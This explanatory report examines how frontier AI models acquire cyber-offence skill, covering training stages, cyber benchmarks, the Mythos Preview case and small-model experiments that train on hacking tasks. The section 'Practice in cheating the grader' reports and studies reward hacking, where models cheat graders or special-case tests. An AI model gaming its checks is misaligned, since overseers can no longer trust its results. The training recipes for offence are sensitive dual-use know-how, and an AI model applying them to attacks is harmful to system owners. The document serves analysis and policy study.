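# Training Frontier AI Models to Be Strong in One Dangerous Domain: The Case of Cyber Offence

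## How a model's skills are formed, and what it means to seek one

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. At present these are large language models, which are neural networks that read and produce text and code. Given the right tools, they can also run programs and operate a computer. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The same model may draft contracts, prove theorems, repair software and, unless safeguards prevent it, break into other people's computers. A model's capability profile is how strong it is in each domain compared with its general level.

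How far does a developer control that profile? Could a company deliberately make a model that is excellent at breaking into computers but ordinary elsewhere, or one that leads the field in mathematics and software engineering but gives an intruder little more help than a textbook would? If the profile is a choice, someone is answerable for it, but if cyber skill simply comes with general progress, a rule aimed at developers who seek it will miss most of the models that are dangerously good at it.

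### Where a developer's choices enter

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and code, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes the quantity to maximise as

$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), D for the body of text, and x_t for the token that comes after the tokens x_<t. No skill appears in the formula. Skills arise because a network predicts the next line of a program better if it has picked up something of how programs work. The developer's influence lies in D: what goes in, what a filter throws out, how often each kind of text turns up. A corpus drawn from the public internet takes in security textbooks, bug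 reports and the source code of flawed programs, whether or not anybody wanted them there.

Many developers now continue the prediction exercise on a smaller, differently weighted body of text, a stage called mid-training. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Apple first trained a model on 6.3 trillion tokens, then on another trillion with less weight on low-quality web pages and more on code and mathematics. Xiaomi went further with MiMo, raising the share of mathematics and code to 70%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives the Xiaomi figure, argues that this stage serves more to instil habits, such as checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach and splitting a goal into parts, than to teach facts.

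Post-training follows, and shapes both skill and conduct. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of requests paired with good answers. (Fine-tuning is also the general word for further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of data or tasks.) Then comes reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the aim is to maximise

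$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mathcal{D}_q,\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

with q a task, o the model's attempt at it and r(o) the reward. The developer picks the set of tasks and also decides what earns a reward. Sometimes a second network supplies the reward, having learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Increasingly a simple rule does it, by comparing the output with a reference answer. The rule works well wherever success is easy to check. A sum is right or wrong, a program passes its tests or fails them, and an attempted break-in reaches the protected file or does not.

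Rewards are not always enough, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites the OctoThinker experiment, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved reasoning in Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training, which had given Qwen some self-correction for the rewards to strengthen but had not done so for Llama. The experiment did not test hacking, but if the same holds for security work, a developer who wants the skill has to prepare the model for it before reinforcement learning begins. Thorough preparation for programming may do part of this.

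Targeted training means choosing data, tasks or rewards to raise skill in one domain. An incidental capability is a skill that results from training aimed at something else. The two are hard to separate in practice because a developer cannot adjust each skill independently. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the choice of training data as a balance between transfer, where practice in one domain helps another, and interference or forgetting, where it does damage. The value of a batch of data depends on the skill wanted, the model and how far its training has progressed.

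Public descriptions of training are too general to show which kind of skill a model has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists public internet data, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. Both lists give the sources of the data without showing how much of it was about hacking.

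### Ability, willingness and access

A claim that a model "cannot" hack may be about what the model can do, what it is willing to do, or what its users can access. ("Willing" here describes a trained pattern of answering or refusing, and implies nothing about motives.) Several models' responses to one request, published in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), show the difference. The request was for a complete tool that gets past the prompts protecting a Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. A thief could use such a tool to take over accounts, but a security tester could also use it to show a client how exposed its staff are.

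If the user comes away with nothing, the model may have lacked the ability and produced code that does not work. Not long ago, that would probably have happened. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that in 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model, instead refused, saying it could not provide such code. It gave much the same answer after OpenAI removed the separate screening that normally surrounds it.

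A user may also never reach a model that is both able and willing to do the task. Anthropic's classifier safeguard for Opus 5, for example, uses a probe to monitor the model's internal activity on all traffic, and passes anything suspicious to a second model that helps decide whether to block the conversation. Claude Fable 5 hands certain cyber requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), lacks the reasoning to complete them. Anthropic offers Fable 5's underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders as Claude Mythos 5. Somebody who tried both products on hacking tasks would probably conclude, wrongly, that only Mythos 5 had been trained for the work.

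GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of a general model with further training for security work, did answer OpenAI's request. Approved customers can use it through OpenAI's Daybreak Red access tier. On an internal set of advanced cyber requests, Sol completed 1.5% with the outer screening in place and 2.0% in the Daybreak Blue tier, which doesn't have that screening. The screening therefore stopped almost nothing that Sol would not have refused anyway. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the same set.

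Most of the jump to 95.0% probably reflects fewer refusals rather than greater skill. The test counts how often a model responds to the request, and on ExploitBench, a hard test of exploit development, Sol without its screening did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting. But OpenAI trained the cyber version both to refuse less and to perform better, so the completion rate alone cannot separate the two effects. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a starker case. GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, completed 95% of the tasks in a test, while GPT-6 Astra scored zero because it refused them all, so its score is not evidence that it lacked the ability.

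Anyone who wants to measure ability therefore has to remove the other two barriers. Anthropic switched off its production safeguards for the cyber tests of Opus 5, and during training it also keeps a "helpful-only" version of a model that has no safeguards. The distinction also matters outside the laboratory, because a developer can change each customer's access without changing the model, but ability is stored in the parameters and is copied with them.

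### The parts of cyber offence and how testers measure them

Breaking into computers takes several skills. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw in software that can be used against its owner. The attacker then needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to gain unauthorised control or access. A serious attack also takes many steps, from a foothold on one machine through others to the attacker's target. A model can be better at one of these skills than at another. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not deliberately train on cyber tasks, came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but stayed well behind it at exploiting them.

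Capture-the-flag tasks are the most familiar test. The model has to obtain a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system, which usually takes some work to find a weakness and some to exploit it. The tasks range from beginner to expert level, but the AI Security Institute points out that even the expert ones test particular skills in isolation.

Other tests measure one part in more detail. For discovery, Anthropic uses about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. The model gets a fully patched program and no hint about where any flaws might be. It scores 0.2 for causing a memory-safety crash and up to 1.0 for seizing control of what the program does next, so a model that finds many flaws but exploits few gets a recognisable pattern of low scores. OpenAI runs a discovery test that also grades how well the model judges the severity of the flaws it finds. Judging severity is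 a large part of the job because a defender with hundreds of reports needs to know which flaws to fix first.

Exploit benchmarks give the model a flaw to exploit, so a model can score well on them and still be poor at finding flaws. ExploitGym, from researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, presents 869 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The model receives the flawed code and an input that triggers the flaw, and succeeds if it runs unauthorised code and reads a secret. A further check confirms that it used the intended flaw, because models sometimes get in through another one. ExploitBench covers 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and divides the path to a full exploit into 16 steps, so that models can earn partial credit. OpenAI considers ExploitBench the harder of the two because it leaves more of the software's protections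 on and gives the model less information about the flaw in advance.

To test operations, testers build cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model can safely attempt a whole attack. "The Last Ones", from the AI Security Institute, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The range is much closer to a real intrusion than a capture-the-flag task, but it has no active defenders and does not penalise the model for setting off alarms. Results also depend on the token budget, and were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already has access.

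### Four relations between a developer and a skill

We cannot tell what a developer was trying to do from a test score or a list of training stages. Suppose a company's new model writes good Welsh. The model could be equally good at Welsh in any of four cases. The company may have sought the skill by collecting Welsh books and rewarding good Welsh answers. It may have foreseen and accepted the skill, because its engineers knew the web data contained Welsh, expected the model to learn some, and did nothing to prevent it. The skill may have been unforeseen, and noticed only when a user wrote in about it. Or the company may have deliberately tried to avoid the skill by filtering out every Welsh page it could find, but the model learned Welsh anyway.

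Apple plainly sought skill in code and mathematics when it gave them more weight. OpenAI appears to have foreseen and accepted some of its models' cyber skill in late 2025, but it also sought some of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November. The company expected the rise to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level, which roughly means that a model can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws the systems' makers don't yet know about, or give real help with complex and stealthy intrusions. OpenAI kept building and added safeguards. The same post also announced investment in making the models stronger at defensive security.

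It is harder to tell from outside whether a skill surprised its developer. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on Anthropic's strongest model of spring 2026, attributes the model's security skills to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, with no training on security tasks. If so, the skills were incidental, but people at Anthropic may still have foreseen them. Even if a skill in one model surprises a developer, the developer can foresee it in the next. Avoiding a skill is also a matter of degree, since leaving security tasks out of the training is a much weaker measure than filtering security material out of the data.

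### Why defenders need the same skill

A developer that seeks cyber skill is not necessarily seeking harm. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's safeguards treats all security capabilities as dual-use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful ends. A company that scans its own code for vulnerabilities does what an attacker would do to that code. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack them, gain entry by unexpected routes, develop exploits and move from machine to machine, because a test that did less would not show what a real intruder could achieve. Their work differs from crime, on Anthropic's account, in who does it and under what authority. Those facts are not properties of the model, and a chat request is seldom enough to prove them.

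This makes it hard to tell from a model's skills whether it received misuse-enabling training, which is training meant to make a model useful for causing harm. A company that protects hospitals and a gang that extorts money from them could use much the same exercises.

The overlap is only partial. Anthropic's list of prohibited uses includes ransomware, programs that wipe data, and sabotage of power or water systems, all of which offer far more to attackers than to defenders. The company admits, though, that defenders regularly use some items on the list, such as techniques for evading detection. Even vulnerability finding differs between the two groups, because defenders normally have the source code of the software they look after, while outsiders often have only the compiled program. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 use this difference. Anyone may ask the model to look for flaws in source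 code, but the classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, including for some people with innocent reasons.

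## Cyber skill that comes from general training

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company explained the origin of the skill in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026): "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." It attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and said the same improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

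If that is right, a company trying to make a model better at programming can end up with one of the strongest hacking tools. Outsiders have not seen the training tasks, so they have to judge the claim from test results and how plausible the explanation is.

### What the model could do

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, was good at finding flaws but could almost never exploit them. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla had since patched, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In a formal version of the test, described in the model's system card, almost every successful run used the same two flaws. That test also left out the sandbox that normally confines a hijacked web page. Mythos Preview still beat the older models after Anthropic removed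 those two flaws. In all, it exploited four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

The gain was smaller on CyberGym, where a model gets a short description of a known vulnerability and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67.

The AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a later round, in which Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of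 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

The later round used a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in training. With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck, though the model had failed to solve Cooling Tower in the first round and its new result there also suggests improvement.

### From fixing programs to breaking them

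The most obvious way that practice at ordinary programming could produce cyber skill is through debugging. A programmer who hears that a program misbehaves reads the code, guesses where it departs from what its author intended, and runs it to check the guess. Someone looking for vulnerabilities does much the same without a bug report, and cares most about misbehaviour that an outsider can trigger. Carlini and colleagues describe the same process in typical runs of Mythos Preview. Given a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, the model reads the code, forms a suspicion, runs the program to test it, adds debugging code where that helps, and writes up whatever it finds.

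Reinforcement learning also contributes to cyber skill. When a model earns a reward only if its program passes the tests, attempts in which it checks its own work, reads the error message and tries again succeed more often, so training strengthens those habits. They matter even more in exploit development, where most first attempts fail. Longer tasks also reward planning, because the model has to keep track of what it has tried, divide a distant goal into nearer ones and recover from mistakes. An intruder moving through a network of many machines needs the same skills.

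Small gains in reliability can also produce a sudden jump in success rates. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the whole chain in 0.7¹⁰ of attempts, or about 3%. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. Real attempts differ because a model can go back and retry, but greater reliability could still take a model from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding without any training in exploitation.

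There is direct evidence that such habits carry over within programming. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that one training pass through 1,700 coding tasks improved first-attempt scores on six outside coding benchmarks. One of the six has tasks that last several hours, unlike any in the training set. The same group had earlier trained a model on long office tasks that involved no software engineering, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. None of these experiments measured hacking, so transfer from programming to security is still an inference.

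Writing the exploit is also the hardest part. A programmer can stop once the cause of a fault is clear, but an exploit writer has to use the fault to take control of the machine, which requires techniques that ordinary debugging rarely uses. Mythos Preview may have learned these techniques in pretraining. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer* cites an argument that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning on checkable reasoning tasks comes from making a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally. If that is right, the coding rewards would have made Mythos Preview reliable at techniques that were already in its pretraining text.

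### Practice in cheating the grader

A more speculative explanation involves reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without properly doing the task. This can happen because the graders used in reinforcement learning are software and have flaws. In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, uberdavid argues that Anthropic's heavy use of reinforcement learning on code in effect rewarded the model for finding rules that a system fails to enforce, which is close to what security researchers do.

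Graders are imperfect. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 solutions from the data used to fine-tune one coding model, and found that 19.4% had passed their tests despite behaving differently from the correct fix on a case that the task described. But many of these may be mistakes that the grader missed, and rewarding a mistake does not teach a model to look for loopholes. Anthropic saw some reward hacking while training Mythos Preview, but its system card does not connect this with the model's cyber skill.

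The hypothesis requires the habit to carry over to new settings. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, on coding tasks with exploitable graders. It then tested the model on unseen tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating or special-casing. Training some versions on a set of rules or values beforehand did not prevent the cheating. These new settings were similar to the training tasks, though, and fooling a unit test is very different from taking over a browser.

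Developers also try to keep models from learning to hack their training tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers graded each submission in a separate environment, removed traces of the reference solution, and gave zero reward whenever a judge model detected a successful hack. A model trained this way is rewarded only for hacks that go undetected. There should be fewer of these, but they may be cleverer.

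Researchers could test the hypothesis by training copies of one model on the same coding tasks, using flawed graders for some copies and repaired graders for the others. They would then compare copies that do equally well at honest programming. If uberdavid is right, the copies trained with flawed graders should be better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities they have never seen.

Such a test would need careful scoring, because a model that has learned to cheat may also cheat on the security test. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) sorted successful capture-the-flag runs into genuine solutions and shortcuts, and found that 89% of the genuine solutions had reached the exploitation stage, compared with 42% of the shortcuts. Counting flags alone could therefore overstate the hacking skill of a model that cheats. A model too weak to pass the visible tests could also be mistaken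 for an honest one, so *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts cheating only among answers that pass them.

### Do all the scores rise together?

If cyber skill is mostly a by-product of general ability, a model's cyber scores should rise and fall with its scores on everything else. Charles Spearman worked out the mathematics for this in 1904, for tests taken by people. His common-factor model, applied to AI, is

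$$x_{mt}=\mu_t+\lambda_t\,g_m+\varepsilon_{mt}$$

Here x is the score of model m on test t. The constant μ is the score expected of a model with average general ability, and g is how far this model's general ability is above or below that average, usually in standard deviations. The loading λ is how strongly the test depends on general ability. The remainder ε covers everything else, including special training, a test format that happens to suit the model, leaked answers and luck.

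Suppose a cyber test has a constant of 40 points and a loading of 12. A model with g = 1.5 should score 40 + 12 × 1.5 = 58. If it scores 60, general ability explains the result well enough. If it scores 80, general ability leaves 22 points unexplained, which could mean that somebody trained the model for the test. If its successor has g = 2.5, the predicted score rises to 70, so general ability can explain a gain of 12 points without any cyber training.

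*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies the method to language models and warns that the analogy with human testing is mathematical rather than cognitive. A common factor is a pattern in the scores and need not correspond to any single thing inside the models.

Models that do well on one benchmark have a strong tendency to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. (On standardised scores, the square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explained at least about 58% of the variance on each benchmark.) Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within a subject,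 such as mathematics or coding, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, between subjects.

The share of variance that one factor explains depends heavily on the choice of models and tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes only about half the variance to the leading component in a broader collection. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models, but that a coding test and a hard knowledge test had a correlation of only 0.04. Earlier studies disagreed even on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two from 2023, one of which found three factors and the other only one. Including models from a wide range of dates also inflates the share, because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test.

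A deeper problem with reading these correlations as evidence of transfer is that benchmark scores would look about the same without it. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives all the scores, from a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are separate but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. A developer who worked only on programming would also improve a model's hacking in the deep world, but not in the contingent one.

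Epoch sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker component, on which models score high if they are good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top-scoring models on this component were all Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the software engineering advantage in most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. This pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding and suggests that a developer's priorities affect a model's relative strengths, although models share a large core of ability.

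Cyber tests were almost entirely missing from Epoch's general index. To build a cyber version it added 34 of them, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. (ECI stands for Epoch Capabilities Index.) The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and tests on one scale. In Epoch's version the predicted score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For the cyber index, Epoch estimates C again from cyber tests alone. A cyber index well above the general one plays the part of a positive remainder in Spearman's equation. Epoch rescales each domain to the pace of the general index, however, so the figures can reveal a one-off jump but cannot show whether cyber skill has grown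 faster than other skills over the years.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version of the index, built from about fifteen benchmarks. The paper placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

That lead could be the remainder or just a large g. Epoch measured it against the past trend in cyber scores, but that comparison can't distinguish the two, because a model that is ahead of trend in general ability will be ahead in hacking too. There are signs that Mythos Preview was ahead in general ability. On Anthropic's internal version of the general index, the company's progress leading up to this model was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one divides the period. The uncertainty is large because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure such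 a model. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports a score of 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, which is 16.6 points above Opus 4.6. At least part of the cyber lead therefore looks like general ability, but how much is unclear because Anthropic's index and Epoch's are on different scales.

### Was there a leap to explain?

Some critics doubted that Mythos Preview was such an advance. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview reported one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the project's earlier tools. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

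Epoch AI accepts much of this. At 21 organisations, the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 262% above the 2025 baseline in May 2026. But Project Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. Epoch thinks the improvement in finding vulnerabilities is mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

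It agrees with Anthropic on exploitation. Some comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Harder benchmarks showed a clear gap between the two models.

The difference between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them bears on where the skill came from. Earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities, as one would expect if that skill grows with general programming ability. Exploitation, which ordinary programming practises least, improved abruptly in one generation. That could be because small gains in reliability at each step compound into a large gain over a long chain of steps, but security-like exercises in post-training could also explain it.

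*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that security needs specialised models and scaling up general ones will not be enough. It cites one study in which AI agents found 9 vulnerabilities and human testers found 49, and another in which success rates were 3.5 to 6 times lower on real vulnerabilities than in capture-the-flag exercises. Both studies date from 2025. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview has since found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Specialised training may still add to what general training provides, but it is now hard to argue that a general-purpose model cannot do serious offensive work.

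### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Anthropic denies only that it explicitly trained the model to have these capabilities. The model could still have been trained on a great deal of security material. Digital Watch wrote that the capabilities were not the result of targeted training, which is a fair paraphrase. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* went further and said that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks at all.

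Pretraining is the most likely source of this skill. The system card describes the pretraining data in the same broad terms as the Opus 5 card, and does not give the share of security writing or state whether Anthropic's filters removed any. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, so it cannot have simply recalled the new vulnerabilities. It could still have recalled the methods, because security researchers have spent decades publishing explanations of how to exploit memory errors.

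Post-training could include security work that isn't labelled as such. Bug-fixing exercises drawn from real projects will probably include some security fixes, and a model has to work out what triggers a memory error to repair it properly. Whether that counts as explicit training depends on whether the term refers to the content of the exercises or to the developer's reason for choosing them. Anthropic attributes the model's above-trend general progress to specific advances by its human researchers and keeps the details confidential.

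The emergence claim has two versions. The first is that general training on data with plenty of security material can produce a model that is very good at hacking without anyone intending it. The results for Mythos Preview support this fairly well, if we accept Anthropic's account of its aims. The second is that the skill would have appeared even without the security material. We can't judge this from Mythos Preview, because Anthropic has published no comparison with a model trained without that material. The later rise in cyber scores from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which Anthropic says also involved no deliberate cyber training, leaves the same question open.

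## Experiments that train small models on hacking tasks

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, allow the kind of comparison that is missing for Mythos Preview. Researchers train a copy of a model on security tasks, then give the original and the copy the same test. Apart from chance variation, the difference in scores comes from the added training, and the original's score shows what the model could already do.

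Most published experiments use models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They show that targeted training can make models considerably better at security tasks, at least those similar to the tasks they were trained on.

### A reward that a program can check

Capture-the-flag tasks suit this work because a program can check each answer. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) also used automatic checking for Linux privilege escalation, in which an intruder with an ordinary account tries to gain full control of the machine. A random secret was stored in a file that only the administrator could open, so a model that read the secret had succeeded.

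A computer can therefore run and score thousands of attempts. Several of the experiments used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, in which the model attempts the same task several times and training compares the attempts with each other. In its simplest form, attempt i gets the score

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_j$$

where r_i is the attempt's reward and k is the number of attempts. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with positive scores, and less likely to repeat what it did in those with negative scores. Suppose a captured flag earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores 7/8 and the others score −1/8. If all eight fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

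The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one success. If the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups will.

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, ran into this limit with Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. They rewarded correct flags and gave smaller rewards for things like code that ran without errors and answers in the right format. On hard codebreaking challenges, the model found flags so rarely that it learned to earn the smaller rewards instead. The researchers then trained it on easy challenges only.

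One way around the problem is to show the model successful attempts by a stronger model before reinforcement learning begins. Another is to reward partial progress, as *Mastermind* (2026) does with milestones on the way to reproducing a vulnerability. *Minerva* (2026) trains models to analyse threats for defenders. It shows a model the answers and has it write explanations for them, then trains it to reach those answers from the question alone. This improved the average performance of four open-weight models across 12 benchmarks.

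The check that decides the reward also has to be accurate. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a larger open-weight model from Xiaomi, trained with reinforcement learning to trigger known flaws in real software. A complex program can crash in dozens of ways, so rewarding any crash would teach the model little about the target flaw. Many testers accept an input if it crashes the flawed version of a program but not the patched one. That test can reject a correct input if the patch is incomplete, and other differences between the versions can also make its result wrong. Xiaomi instead checked whether the crash matched the type and location of the original fault.

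### Copying successful attempts

CTF-Dojo is a set of 658 capture-the-flag challenges packaged so that models can attempt them automatically. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324, attempt the challenges. They kept 486 records of successful attempts and fine-tuned weaker Qwen3 models of three sizes to imitate them. They used the flags only to choose which attempts the smaller models would imitate, so this was not reinforcement learning.

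The paper's headline gain of "up to 9.9%" is in percentage points. Across 323 tasks from three benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model's average success rate rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, a relative gain of 45%. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 13.3% to 18.9%, and the 14-billion one from 20.1% to 25.7%. The largest model did best on high-school challenges, where its score rose from 65.9% to 83.5%, while on university-level challenges it rose only from 4.7% to 10.4%.

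The trained 32-billion-parameter model also did better than both of its teachers, which scored 30.3% and 24.5%. This is less surprising given that it was trained only on their successful attempts, and in some of those the teachers had hints from published solutions. But the teachers solved only 274 of the 658 challenges, so the other 384 contributed nothing to the training.

### Learning by trial and error

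*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model earned rewards for predicting the next step in written accounts of more than 500 expert break-ins to practice machines. In the second, it attempted live capture-the-flag tasks and learned from the results.

With three tries per task, the model's success rate rose from 3.0% to 24.2% on AutoPenBench, a penetration-testing benchmark, and from 7.5% to 15.0% on Cybench, a set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. But both benchmarks are small. The trained model solved eight of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks instead of one, and six of Cybench's 40 instead of three.

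With any one stage alone, the model solved only three AutoPenBench tasks. Kong and colleagues also tried plain imitation of the expert accounts, which didn't improve results on either benchmark, although imitation had worked for CTF-Dojo. The expert accounts may have been harder to learn from because another model had to reconstruct the experts' reasoning afterwards, whereas CTF-Dojo's records came from models doing the same kind of work as the model being trained.

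Muzsai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for about 250 steps on automatically generated codebreaking challenges. Afterwards, it solved 88% of test challenges at least once in eight attempts. The size of the improvement is unclear because they report the base model's score as 35% in the introduction but 10% in the results. The 10% appears to cover challenges of all difficulties, while they describe the 88% as a score on easy ones. If so, 35% is probably the fairer baseline and the gain is 53 percentage points, which is still large.

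The trained model was also inconsistent. It solved only 24% of the challenges at least five times in eight attempts. Some of what it learned had little to do with codebreaking. Before training, it often wrote a working program but made up an answer instead of running it. The share of answers in the required format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% within the first 50 training steps. The share of attempts that solved the challenge rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole of training.

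Normann and colleagues report the most reliable improvement. They used Qwen3 4B, the smallest of these models, and tested it ten times on each of 12 privilege-escalation scenarios. The base model succeeded in 40.8% of runs. After it was trained to imitate 2,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, it succeeded in 79.2%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 93.3%. The researchers kept the test's passwords, file locations and other specific details out of the training, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

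### What the base model could already do

In Kong and colleagues' experiment, training raised the number of AutoPenBench tasks the model solved from one to eight, but raised the share of subtasks it completed only from 29.7% to 33.4%. The comparison is rough because a model can solve a task without completing all of its listed subtasks. Still, it suggests that training mainly helped the model combine steps it could already perform, as in the earlier example of a ten-step exploit.

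A low base score can also mean that the model needs clearer instructions. When Normann and colleagues replaced their detailed prompt with a minimal one, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7%. The fully trained model stayed between 88.3% and 91.7% with every prompt they tried, so training had made it much less dependent on detailed instructions.

*Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training cyber models, also found that training improved efficiency. In a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, the base model kept submitting candidate answers and used the checker's responses to guide its search, while the trained model needed fewer submissions. Exploiting vulnerabilities remained harder. On two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the trained model obtained a building block for an exploit, which falls short of taking control of the program.

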